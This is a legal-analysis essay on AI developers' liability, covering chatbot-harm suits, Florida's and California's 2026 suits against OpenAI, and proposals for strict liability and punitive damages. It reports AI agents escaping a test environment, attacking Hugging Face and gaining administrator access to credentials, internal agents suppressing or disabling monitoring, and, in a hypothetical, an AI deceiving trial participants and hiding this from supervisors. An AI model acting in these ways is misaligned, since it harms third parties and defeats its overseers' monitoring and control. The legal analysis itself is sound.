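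OpenAI is relying on a similar distinction in Florida, where it has asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. The plaintiffs say ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI argues ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot isn't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime.

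The judge in Garcia's case treated Character.AI as a product where the claim concerned the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not where it concerned the ideas the chatbot expressed. This distinction is workable for age checks but much harder to apply to flattery, because a chatbot's tone is both a design choice and part of what it says. Her ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the settlement ended any chance of an appeal.

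Some claims would survive even if plaintiffs lost the argument over products. The Los Angeles judge had already ruled out strict product liability for social media, and K.G.M. won on negligence. That required K.G.M. to show that the companies were careless, which made their internal documents more important.

As a separate defence, developers can argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output even if the chatbot is a product. In Garcia's case, the judge said she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the same dispute has arisen in one of the Florida State cases.

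An admission can defeat a First Amendment defence. In the 1990s the families of three murder victims sued the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual the killer had followed. The publisher conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it had intended criminals to use the book, and an appeals court held in 1997 that the First Amendment did not protect the publisher. No AI developer has conceded a similar intent, which is different from knowing that a model might help a criminal.

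Section 230 fits chatbots less well than social media, because OpenAI's model, rather than another user, writes the answers. A Stanford Law School post predicts that OpenAI will still raise it as a defence against Nippon Life, an insurer that accuses ChatGPT of practising law without a licence. The post argues that OpenAI's published safety reports make it harder for the company to claim neutrality, because they explain in detail how it shapes its models' answers. But OpenAI's lawyers could cite the same reports as evidence that the company gave warnings.

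### Florida's case against OpenAI and Altman

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten counts, nine of which name Altman. Four of the ten are under the state's consumer protection law, which allows up to $10,000 per wilful violation. The others are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The state alleges that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT. If a court found one wilful violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million.

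In February 2015, Altman warned that superhuman AI might wipe out humanity. OpenAI did not yet exist, so the warning is hard to attribute to the company, but plaintiffs who name Altman as a defendant can attribute it to him. The warning was still about a hypothetical machine, and it came more than seven years before ChatGPT.

Florida's complaint uses Altman's statement mainly in the count for defective design, which depends on whether a product's dangers outweigh its benefits. Florida argues that the defendants knew their product could cause, "according to them", the extinction of humanity, and that this risk outweighs any benefit of a chatbot. This is one of the complaint's weaker arguments, because Altman was describing a future system that doesn't care about people, and Florida is suing over a chatbot on sale now. The complaint's next paragraph covers advice about self-harm and violence.

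Florida also quotes Altman's statement that he keeps guns, gold, antibiotics and gas masks in case AI attacks, and accuses him of planning for his own safety while ignoring the safety of Floridians. The quotation might help show indifference, although when he gave this list in 2016, he was also talking about a man-made virus and nuclear war.

OpenAI wrote in its 2023 report on GPT-4 that the model might offer "advice on committing crimes" when given unsafe input. Florida cites this as evidence that OpenAI had known for years about the kind of harm that followed. The same passage introduces OpenAI's methods for making the model refuse such requests, so it is also evidence that OpenAI took some care.

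The state bases its gross negligence claim on the May 2024 release of GPT-4o. It alleges that OpenAI moved the launch to the day before a Google release, that it cut months of safety testing to one week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. Altman's role matters because an executive is generally liable only for wrongs he personally took part in. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had not cut corners on safety. The state reserves the right to seek punitive damages on this count and on both product liability counts.

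The fraud count, the only one not brought against Altman, is about a reassurance rather than a warning. OpenAI advertised that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". The complaint also cites the company's statement that safety is core to its mission, which a court would probably find too vague to be false. "Safe by default" is easier to test, because Florida can compare it with what ChatGPT told teenagers and with the age checks and parental controls OpenAI had in place. OpenAI might reply that it promised very little by saying only that ChatGPT "helps" keep teens safe.

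The table sets out how much more a plaintiff has to prove after relying on each kind of statement or record.

| Statement or record | What it shows | What a plaintiff would still have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's 2015 warning about extinction | He thought superhuman AI could be deadly | Nearly everything about ChatGPT and the injury |
| OpenAI's 2023 report that GPT-4 might advise on crimes | It knew that its models could produce this kind of answer | The safeguards were inadequate and the answer contributed to the crime |
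| OpenAI's April 2025 statement about "disingenuous" support | One version of GPT-4o flattered users | The user had a version with this fault, and it contributed to the injury |
| OpenAI's August 2025 statement about long conversations | Its safeguards had a specific weakness | It knew about the weakness before the injury |
| Alleged flags on a user's messages | Its systems had detected danger to that user | It had a duty to intervene, and doing so would have prevented the injury |

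A federal judge sent Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). When Florida sued, it said a separate criminal investigation into the Florida State shooting was ongoing.

Two weeks later, Florida asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the motion also seeks to keep minors off ChatGPT and restrict the chatbot's use of first-person language. The motion cites break-ins by OpenAI's agents, which also prompted California's suit. The state argues that the defendants have "publicly endorsed" such limits and asked the government to "tie them to the mast". *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (Perry, 2026) reports that Attorney General James Uthmeier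 also says OpenAI has admitted it can't regulate its own technology.

General warnings help Florida's request for an injunction more than they would help a claim for damages. An injunction is meant to prevent future harm that money could not repair, which includes extinction. But OpenAI's leaders have mostly asked for limits on every developer, and Florida's order would bind only OpenAI. The state must also connect its consumer protection claims, which concern a chatbot Floridians already use, to the training of models that OpenAI has not yet sold them. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

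## California's suit against OpenAI

Florida's lawsuit is mostly about a chatbot that people already use. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over models it was still testing.

That July, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it found out only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

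California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI Group, the business, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it. The state claims that they broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which targets unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). It also claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance.

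California cites OpenAI's own warnings to show that the company could foresee the attack. The state also says that OpenAI's assurances deceived people about how well prepared the company was.

### Warnings as proof of foreseeability

According to the complaint, OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks "for nearly a decade", and the July attack was "entirely foreseeable".

The older warnings are weaker evidence than they sound. In a February 2018 report, OpenAI staff and their co-authors predicted that AI would make labour-intensive cyberattacks cheaper. But the report was about people using AI maliciously, which is a different risk from OpenAI's own models leaving a test environment on their own.

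More recent statements are closer to what happened. In February 2026, Altman said that a new coding model was the first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework (Fortune, 2026). KQED reports that OpenAI deliberately switched off its models' usual safety filters for the July test to measure how well the models could hack. The company therefore knew that its models were good at hacking and that their usual safety filters were off.

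The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's resources. If an employee reported such a sign in June, that report would help the state's case more than everything OpenAI has published since 2018.

OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing, and the complaint made this admission public. The complaint's introduction doesn't give the dates of these incidents, which affect what they can help prove. Losses of control before July would help prove that the attack was foreseeable, while later ones would only help show that the danger continues. The incidents may also vary a lot in severity. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one OpenAI model escaped and posted on a website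 for programmers, while other agents gained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's passwords.

OpenAI can't defend itself by saying that the agents acted on their own, because California law has barred developers since January 2026 from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm" (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). Developers may still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, so evidence of what they expected matters more than before.

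### Assurances as deception

The state says OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, in test environments strong enough to contain the models. It calls these assurances misleading because, it alleges, OpenAI did not follow its own policies. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports a specific allegation that the company lacked the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework.

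The state's most persuasive fact is that OpenAI learned of the attack from the victim. A company that constantly watches its agents should notice when hundreds of them spend two and a half days attacking someone else.

Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Even if OpenAI sincerely believed its earlier assurances, that would not be a complete defence, because under the Unfair Competition Law the state has to show only that the statements were likely to deceive the public. It doesn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone, or that anyone relied on the statements and lost money. Private plaintiffs under the same law must have lost money or property themselves, which could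 be a problem for the four nonprofits that sued OpenAI and other developers that month.

OpenAI may also argue that it can't have deceived people about a danger it had publicised for years. A similar argument defeated New York City's suit against the oil companies. The argument is weaker here because OpenAI's warnings and assurances were about different things. Suppose a zoo tells visitors that its tigers are deadly and that keepers check the fence every hour. The first statement gives visitors more reason to care whether the second is true. If nobody has checked the fence for a week, the zoo can't defend itself by saying it warned them about the tigers.

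OpenAI could also argue in its defence that safety reports contribute to public debate, which the First Amendment protects more strongly than advertising. Nike made this argument after critics accused it of lying about conditions in the factories that made its shoes. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that Nike's statements were commercial speech, so a plaintiff could sue over them under the Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI's statements about how it tests its products are similar, at least when it addresses them to customers. A technical paper for other researchers would be harder to classify as commercial speech.

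### Is unsafe testing a public nuisance?

To prove a public nuisance, the state must show a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that many people share. California's courts applied this law in a case against three lead paint companies, and a judge ordered them to pay $1.15 billion towards making homes safe. In 2017 an appeals court limited the order to older houses but upheld the companies' liability, and they settled for $305 million in 2019.

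The lead paint case depended partly on whether the companies actually knew of the hazard when they promoted the paint for use indoors. Actual knowledge is harder to prove than foreseeability, which requires only that a sensible company would have realised the danger. OpenAI's statements about its models could therefore be especially useful evidence for this claim.

The state may find it hardest to identify the shared right. Hugging Face is one private company, and it can sue for its own losses. The state argues that anything that relies on a computer or an internet connection could be at risk, and cites other incidents as support. OpenAI's agents also attacked databases of widely used code, edited or disrupted reference websites, and took data from Australian government sites. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that agents entered their systems.

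OpenAI could cite a 2021 decision in which Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids. The court declined to extend nuisance law to the sale of lawful products. California's courts have been more willing to do so. OpenAI was also still running these agents itself, whereas a paint or drug company gives up control of its product when it sells it.

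OpenAI could also argue that it has already dealt with the danger. *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Holtzclaw, 2026) quotes an August statement in which the company promised more isolated test environments, less internet access and more monitoring. California generally doesn't let plaintiffs use such improvements to prove earlier fault, because that could discourage companies from making repairs. But in the same statement, OpenAI said that its models, "absent sufficient safeguards", can find and exploit weaknesses across multiple computer systems. The state can use that sentence to argue that the public still depends on OpenAI's safeguards working.

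### What OpenAI could have to pay or change

The state seeks an injunction, an order to end the nuisance, and disgorgement, which means giving up profits from unlawful conduct. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, or $5,000 per violation combined. The total penalty depends largely on what the court counts as a violation. None of these remedies would compensate Hugging Face.

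| Possible violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control in testing | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each action the agents took in the attack | 17,600 | $88 million |
| Each Californian who saw a misleading assurance | 1 million (hypothetical) | $5 billion |

Courts have penalized misleading communications individually before. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 communications. OpenAI's assurances could therefore cost it far more than the attack.

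Disgorgement is harder to calculate because nobody buys an experimental model. The court might instead look at what OpenAI saved by not monitoring it properly. If monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, as OpenAI estimated for Astra, the company would have saved about $20 million by running $100 million worth of tests without it.

An injunction could do more than a fine to change how OpenAI works. A judge could require specific monitoring, outside checks and regular incident reports, and punish the company for disobeying. According to Headwaters Wire, the complaint describes a voluntary pause, from 25 September to 1 October, in training OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI could end that pause whenever it liked, but would need a court's permission to end an injunction. However, a judge with no technical background would have to decide which tests are safe enough.

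### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from its instructions or goals.

LawAI, a research institute, reports that by 24 August Anthropic, Meta and the UK government's AI Security Institute had also announced serious failures to contain agents. These failures could help OpenAI argue that reasonable precautions don't always work. But a court can find that a whole industry has been careless, as one did in the tugboat case of 1932.

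Pusateri's reply could also help the state prove foreseeability. If every major lab had identified the problem before July, OpenAI should have foreseen it too. OpenAI's lawyers would probably say that the labs did not recognise how serious the problem was until that summer.

The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI cooperated. The California Attorney General announced a formal demand for information at the end of September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In the complaint, the state describes the response as "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. The state also accuses the company of withholding details about the full range of incidents it knows of (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking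 spree*, 2026).

This dispute may help explain why the complaint relies so much on public statements. Bonta sued less than seven weeks after serving the subpoena, without many of the internal records he wanted. His lawyers can now try to get those records in discovery.

### Why California relied on general law

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, did not fit this attack well. Its reporting requirement excludes this kind of test, and the frameworks it makes developers follow cover only catastrophic risks, defined as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The attack on Hugging Face did far less harm.

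The state alleges that OpenAI broke its Preparedness Framework, but that may not have violated SB 53, because OpenAI has had a separate framework for its legal duties since May. (In February, before this separation, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released its coding model.) SB 53 also provides only for fines, whereas the general laws allow a judge to order changes.

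OpenAI might object that the state is using general law to impose duties the legislature left out of SB 53. California's Supreme Court addressed this kind of objection in 1999, holding that plaintiffs can't use the Unfair Competition Law against conduct the legislature has clearly permitted, but that the legislature doesn't permit conduct merely by failing to prohibit it. SB 53 doesn't require developers to report every failed safety test, but it also doesn't permit them to run tests that endanger other people.

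California's computer crime law would have raised a different problem, because it requires knowing access. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI under that law on 29 September. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) describes the case as a landmark. According to Bot Mutiny, the nonprofit alleges that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's systems "knowingly and without permission", and OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The company's failure to notice the attack is embarrassing in a case about its monitoring, but it helps OpenAI under this law. The company's warnings show only that it knew such attacks were possible.

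### The 2025 restructuring agreement

Bonta already had commitments from OpenAI under an October 2025 agreement, in which he agreed not to oppose the restructuring that turned its business into a public benefit corporation. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports, citing Politico, that the agreement is binding and requires a committee to review the safety and security of each model. The committee can demand safeguards or stop a release. On safety and security questions, OpenAI's directors must consider the company's mission and not shareholders' profits.

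This agreement is much closer to an enforceable promise than OpenAI's public assurances. If the company broke it, Bonta would not have to show that anyone had read the promise or that the public was in danger. But the title of the complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance statute, and the state has not presented the case as a claim for breach of the agreement.

One possible reason is that the committee's clearest power is to stop a release, but the agents escaped during a test. If the committee never reviewed the models involved, the state might be able to argue that OpenAI had broken the agreement. If it reviewed them and allowed the test, OpenAI may have kept the agreement even though the attack happened.

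### Other governments

The attack has also led to inquiries outside California. Park reports in *15 Republican State Attorneys General Issue Preservation Demand to OpenAI* that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, led a group that told OpenAI to keep its evidence. (The headline gives 15 states, but the article lists Iowa and 15 others.) Such a demand makes it much riskier for OpenAI to delete old messages about agents escaping, though it doesn't accuse the company of breaking a particular law.

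The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" the July model, although the agents came from an internal test. The distinction could matter in court because many safety rules apply mainly to released products. At least eight other states are suing OpenAI over a different subject, harm from its chatbot, although the Florida Attorney General also makes a public nuisance claim.

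The European Commission reportedly plans to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. It could rely directly on the AI Act's duties to reduce risks and secure models, so it would not need to prove deception or a public nuisance. But the Act's research exemption may make this harder. So in both California and Europe, the laws written specifically for AI may apply least clearly to the stage at which these agents escaped.

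### When will a court hear about extinction?

In Musk's 2026 trial against OpenAI, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers barred Musk's expert witness, Stuart Russell, from discussing the risk of human extinction from AI, but let him discuss other dangers. Her main reason was that the chance of extinction, whether 50% or zero, was irrelevant to whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission.

Federal judges can also exclude relevant evidence if it is much more likely to prejudice or confuse the jury than to help it. Testimony that AI might kill everyone, including the jurors, is an obvious candidate for exclusion. Musk lost in May because the jury found that he had sued too late, and Gonzalez Rogers accepted that finding. The outcome is therefore weak evidence of whether Russell's views on extinction would have helped Musk.

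Her ruling doesn't bind the judge in California's case, but the same question of relevance will arise. Russell's views on extinction would add little to the claim that OpenAI misled people about its monitoring. Testimony about how agents escape and whether they could escape again would be directly relevant to an injunction. A forecast of extinction might be relevant too, if the state can connect it to the tests it wants the judge to restrict.

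Prejudice should matter less in this case because a judge will probably decide it without a jury. California's Supreme Court held in 2020 that defendants have no right to a jury when the government seeks penalties or an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law. Judges can be frightened too, but under the rules they are presumed to be better than jurors at ignoring evidence that proves nothing.

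The complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The state may have difficulty using these warnings as evidence, because California has no equivalent of the federal rule that admits an employee's statements about their work. The state would probably have to show that OpenAI authorised the employees to speak for it, or call them as witnesses.

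### Would silence have been safer?

A company that had never warned about cyberattacks would be only slightly better off. The state could still prove foreseeability from the company's internal records and from what other developers had published. KQED reports, for example, that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model escaped from a sealed test environment after a researcher challenged it to. Any developer testing a similar model that summer should have known containment could fail. The table shows how warnings and assurances would affect the state's two claims.

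| | No assurances about monitoring | Misleading assurances about monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Company never warned | Nuisance claim, based on internal records and other developers' reports | Nuisance and deception claims |
| Company warned | Nuisance claim, with the company's own warnings as extra evidence | Both claims, and the warnings make the assurances more important |

The assurances hurt OpenAI's legal position more than the warnings did, because without them the state would have little basis for its deception claim. But a developer can't easily avoid describing its safeguards. Customers ask about them, and SB 53 and EU law require large developers to document how they manage serious risks. It is safer for a company to describe only the monitoring it has in place, and to correct the description when the monitoring fails.

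Developers are more tempted to stay silent about incidents than about general risks. OpenAI could not have kept the July attack quiet for long, because Hugging Face had detected the breach and announced it first. Many other escapes would be easier to hide. When KQED reported on the attack, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, but KQED noted that other developers had not necessarily avoided them. A developer that finds an escape nobody else has noticed can expect an admission to attract investigators and lawsuits, and no American law generally requires it to tell the public.

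## Proposals for strict liability and punitive damages

Under current law, a victim who quotes a developer's warning must usually still prove that the developer took too little care. Legal scholars and campaigners have proposed several ways to change that. An admission would help victims far more under some of these proposals, and hardly at all under others.

### Can a stated probability prove negligence?

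The best-known test of negligence comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand, who had also decided the tugboat case of 1932, reasoned that an owner must take a precaution if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the accident and *L* is the loss it would cause. If the precaution only makes the accident less likely, *P* is the reduction in probability.

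Suppose criminals use a model in a cyberattack that does $300 billion of damage. Three more months of testing would have cost the developer $2 billion and halved the chance of such an attack. Before the release, the chief executive told an interviewer that the chance was 4%. If so, testing would have cut it by two percentage points, preventing $6 billion of expected damage (0.02 × $300 billion). That is more than the testing would have cost, so the developer was negligent by Hand's test. But an expert for the developer might put the original chance at 0.1%. Testing would then have prevented only $150 million of expected damage, and skipping it was reasonable. The developer was negligent only if the original chance was above about 1.3%, so the chief executive's remark could decide the case.

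Real admissions are much harder to use. Hubinger's figure of over 10% within ten years covers the whole industry and mainly concerns systems that nobody has built yet. Spread evenly, 10% over a decade is about 1% a year, and Hubinger has not said how much of that any one company's precautions would remove. The figure would also seem to justify any precaution, including closing the company. At $10 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, and a 10% chance of that is an expected loss of $8 quadrillion. Few judges would let a jury rely on that calculation.

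A judge might still let the jury hear the number, because the federal rules exempt a party's own statements from the usual standards for opinion evidence. But jurors rarely see Hand's formula. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026) quotes California's standard instruction, under which jurors consider what a reasonably careful person would have done. They could then ask whether a careful person who believed in a 4% chance of disaster would have released the model. The remark could hurt the developer even if no juror did the calculation, while a rival whose chief executive had never made an estimate would not face that question.

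### Is frontier AI abnormally dangerous?

Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove that a developer failed to take reasonable care. American courts often follow the Restatement of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Its latest version applies strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, which are those that create a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and that are not in common usage.

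A developer who says that nobody knows how to make AI safe seems to concede the first condition. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) bases the case on developers' own statements that their models are getting better at hacking and that the models' guardrails will always be imperfect.

This argument could put OpenAI in a difficult position over the 80 times it lost control of its agents. If OpenAI says it took every reasonable precaution, it supports the claim that the danger remains despite care, but if it says better precautions would have worked, it helps a plaintiff prove negligence. OpenAI could avoid this by arguing that the remaining risk was not "highly significant", or not a risk of physical harm. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to injuries and property damage, not stolen data.

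Developers can also point out that the starkest admissions are about superintelligence, and that Hubinger himself called the risk from current models low. Another reply is that courts distinguish between using a dangerous thing and selling it. The Restatement's commentary treats the improper use of guns, not their sale, as the danger, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts typically don't hold manufacturers strictly liable for dangerous objects that have left their control. That reply would help a developer that publishes a model's weights and no longer controls them, but not OpenAI in the case of the July attack, which came from its own test.

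Under the latest Restatement, common usage rules out strict liability, while the 1977 version treats it as one of six factors. Whether frontier AI is in common usage depends on which activity a court considers. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that training a frontier model is clearly uncommon because it takes so much computing power. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many developers, which would weaken that argument each year.

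Ramakrishnan also doubts that courts could decide which capabilities count as abnormally dangerous. A model that can attack a power grid on its own might qualify, but a model that finds flaws in sophisticated code, or only in simple code, is harder to classify. These capabilities differ in how much risk they create and how good the reasons for releasing them are, and courts already consider both in negligence cases. Because there are so many objections, a state legislature is more likely than a court to call frontier AI abnormally dangerous.

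### Punitive damages for disasters that did not happen

Even under strict liability, some disasters would be too large for any company to pay for. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes charging developers for that risk in advance by awarding punitive damages in smaller cases.

In Weil's example, an AI system is running a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces some into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred of them each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury finds that deploying the system also created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. Dividing that among the hundred gives each person $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

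The jury would have to estimate the risk at the time the company deployed the system. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024), Weil says this should be the estimate a reasonable person would have made with the information the company had or should have had. An admission could therefore greatly increase the award. In the drug trial, an internal email putting the chance of catastrophe at 0.5% instead of 0.2% could add $3 billion. Amodei's 25% estimate would matter less, because Weil said in the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that the jury should consider the particular system, not AI in general. A company's lawyers would probably respond to this rule by telling its staff to stop writing down probabilities.

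One objection is that companies would learn to prevent only the small failures that lead to lawsuits. Weil's formula for each plaintiff's punitive damages, *S*, tries to prevent this:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ).

*N* is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate. *C*ₚ is the plaintiff's own loss, and *C*ₜ is the total compensable harm expected from the company's conduct. *E*ₚ measures how closely the plaintiff's kind of injury is linked to the catastrophic risk. It equals 1 if precautions that halve the injuries also halve that risk. *E*ₐ is the average *E* across all compensable injuries.

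Suppose the system deceived only 50 of the 100 participants and injured the other 50 through errors in calculating doses. Preventing deception reduces the catastrophic risk proportionally (*E*ₚ = 1), but preventing dosing errors reduces it only slightly (*E*ₚ = 0.2), so the average *E*ₚ is 0.6. Each deceived participant would get about $33 million and each victim of a dosing error about $7 million. The total is still $2 billion, but the company now has much more reason to prevent deception.

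The formula also raises the award if small failures become rarer. If the company cuts the chance of any lawsuit to 10% without making a catastrophe less likely, *C*ₜ falls to a tenth of its former value. The award in a successful case then rises tenfold to $20 billion, and the company's expected payment stays at $2 billion. But if the chance of a lawsuit falls to one in 1,000, the award would have to be $2 trillion, which the company couldn't pay. The objection therefore holds for companies that eliminate almost all small failures. Weil acknowledges the problem in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*.

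Current law is also an obstacle. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never occurred. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. In the drug trial, punitive damages would be 200 times the compensation. At nine times, the participants would get a total of $90 million in punitive damages, or 4.5% of the expected catastrophic loss. A legislature could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness, but it could not override a constitutional limit on the ratio.

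### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale and co-wrote the 2024 article with van der Merwe, thinks courts should mostly keep negligence and improve it. His main objection to strict liability is that a developer would have to pay for all the harm its models cause while collecting only part of the benefit. Suppose a careful company offers a medical chatbot that is worth $100 million a year to patients. The company earns $20 million a year from it, and unavoidable wrong diagnoses cause $30 million of harm. Under strict liability, the company loses $10 million a year and withdraws the chatbot, even though the benefit to patients exceeds the harm by $70 million. Under negligence, the company owes nothing if it took reasonable care, so it keeps the chatbot running.

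Weil would solve this with subsidies for useful kinds of AI. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not stop a developer from making its model refuse useful but risky questions, such as how much of a medicine is safe to take. The government would have to reward particular answers in particular circumstances, which it is unlikely to do well. This argument is strong for everyday harms but weaker for catastrophes, because few useful products depend on a company being free to risk a catastrophe.

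The two also disagree about whether negligence law can apply to the decision to build a dangerous model at all. Weil thinks it can't, because courts ask which precaution the company should have taken, and sometimes no known precaution would have worked. Ramakrishnan responds with cases in which going ahead at all was the careless act. In 1951 a British judge wrote that people should not play cricket on a ground where the game creates a substantial risk to others. In 2014 Pennsylvania's highest court held that a company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to take.

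If Ramakrishnan is right, a developer that admits it can't make a model safe gives a negligence plaintiff a good argument that it should not have released the model. He thinks a developer that used this inability as its defence would risk punitive damages. He looked for an AI company that had told a court its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The companies all said they had taken reasonable precautions. In public, by contrast, some of their senior staff say nobody knows how to control what they are building.

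Ramakrishnan's other argument concerns companies that could not pay for a disaster. In his example, a company with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion of damage. The table shows the sum of the company's safety spending and its expected payments to victims, assuming it can lose at most its $5 billion.

| Safety spending | Chance of disaster | Expected cost under strict liability | Under negligence, if $50 million of safety is enough | Under negligence, if the court requires $200 million |
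|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million | $75 million |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability, the company does best by spending $10 million. Ramakrishnan says that negligence gives it a significant incentive to adopt both of the more expensive options, but his figures support only part of that claim. The company would spend $50 million if it expected a court to accept that as reasonable care. Hand's formula requires the full $200 million, because the last $150 million prevents $800 million of expected harm. If a court required this, the company would spend only $10 million. A developer with Anthropic's $249 billion would spend the full $200 million under strict liability, or under negligence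 if the court required it.

Ramakrishnan would make negligence easier to prove in some cases. If a chatbot encouraged a user to commit suicide, for example, the jury could infer from that alone that the developer had been careless. The victim would then depend less on the developer's admissions and internal documents.

Because any kind of liability can discourage companies from investigating risks, he suggests that legislators consider extra damages against developers that fail to look for harm or disclose it, and personal liability for directors who cause a catastrophe without having employed independent evaluators. These measures would also penalize silence. But he doubts that they would be enough, and calls for regulation that requires developers to investigate risks before anyone is hurt.

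### A model bill

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (July 2026) is a proposed bill for state legislatures. It would settle the Restatement question by declaring that developing, training and releasing a frontier model is an abnormally dangerous activity. The developer would be strictly liable if the model caused at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption to critical infrastructure.

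Under the bill, companies that contributed to the same model would each be liable for the full amount and could then recover shares from one another. Customers, universities and cloud providers would not be liable unless they were frontier developers themselves or under common control with one. A developer could not use a contract to pass the cost to its customers. If a developer released a model's weights, it would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years.

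Victims would have much less use for a developer's admissions under this bill, because they would not have to prove carelessness. Developers could therefore speak about danger with less legal risk. Admissions would still help show that a catastrophe involving released weights was foreseeable, or support punitive damages under other laws. Ramakrishnan says strict liability would at most partly solve the problem of developers staying silent, since evidence of blame would still tend to raise the damages.

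The thresholds create odd results. If an accident killed 99 people and did no other large-scale harm, their families would have to prove negligence, but one more death would remove that burden. The bill also adds up deaths over 12 months, so a hundred unrelated deaths that one developer's chatbots caused in a year could count as a catastrophe.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of the bill, describes the covered models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The bill itself applies that threshold to the developer, which must have carried out at least one such training run. Under that wording, a smaller model could still be covered if its developer had once crossed the threshold. The difference matters because Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer operations than the threshold.

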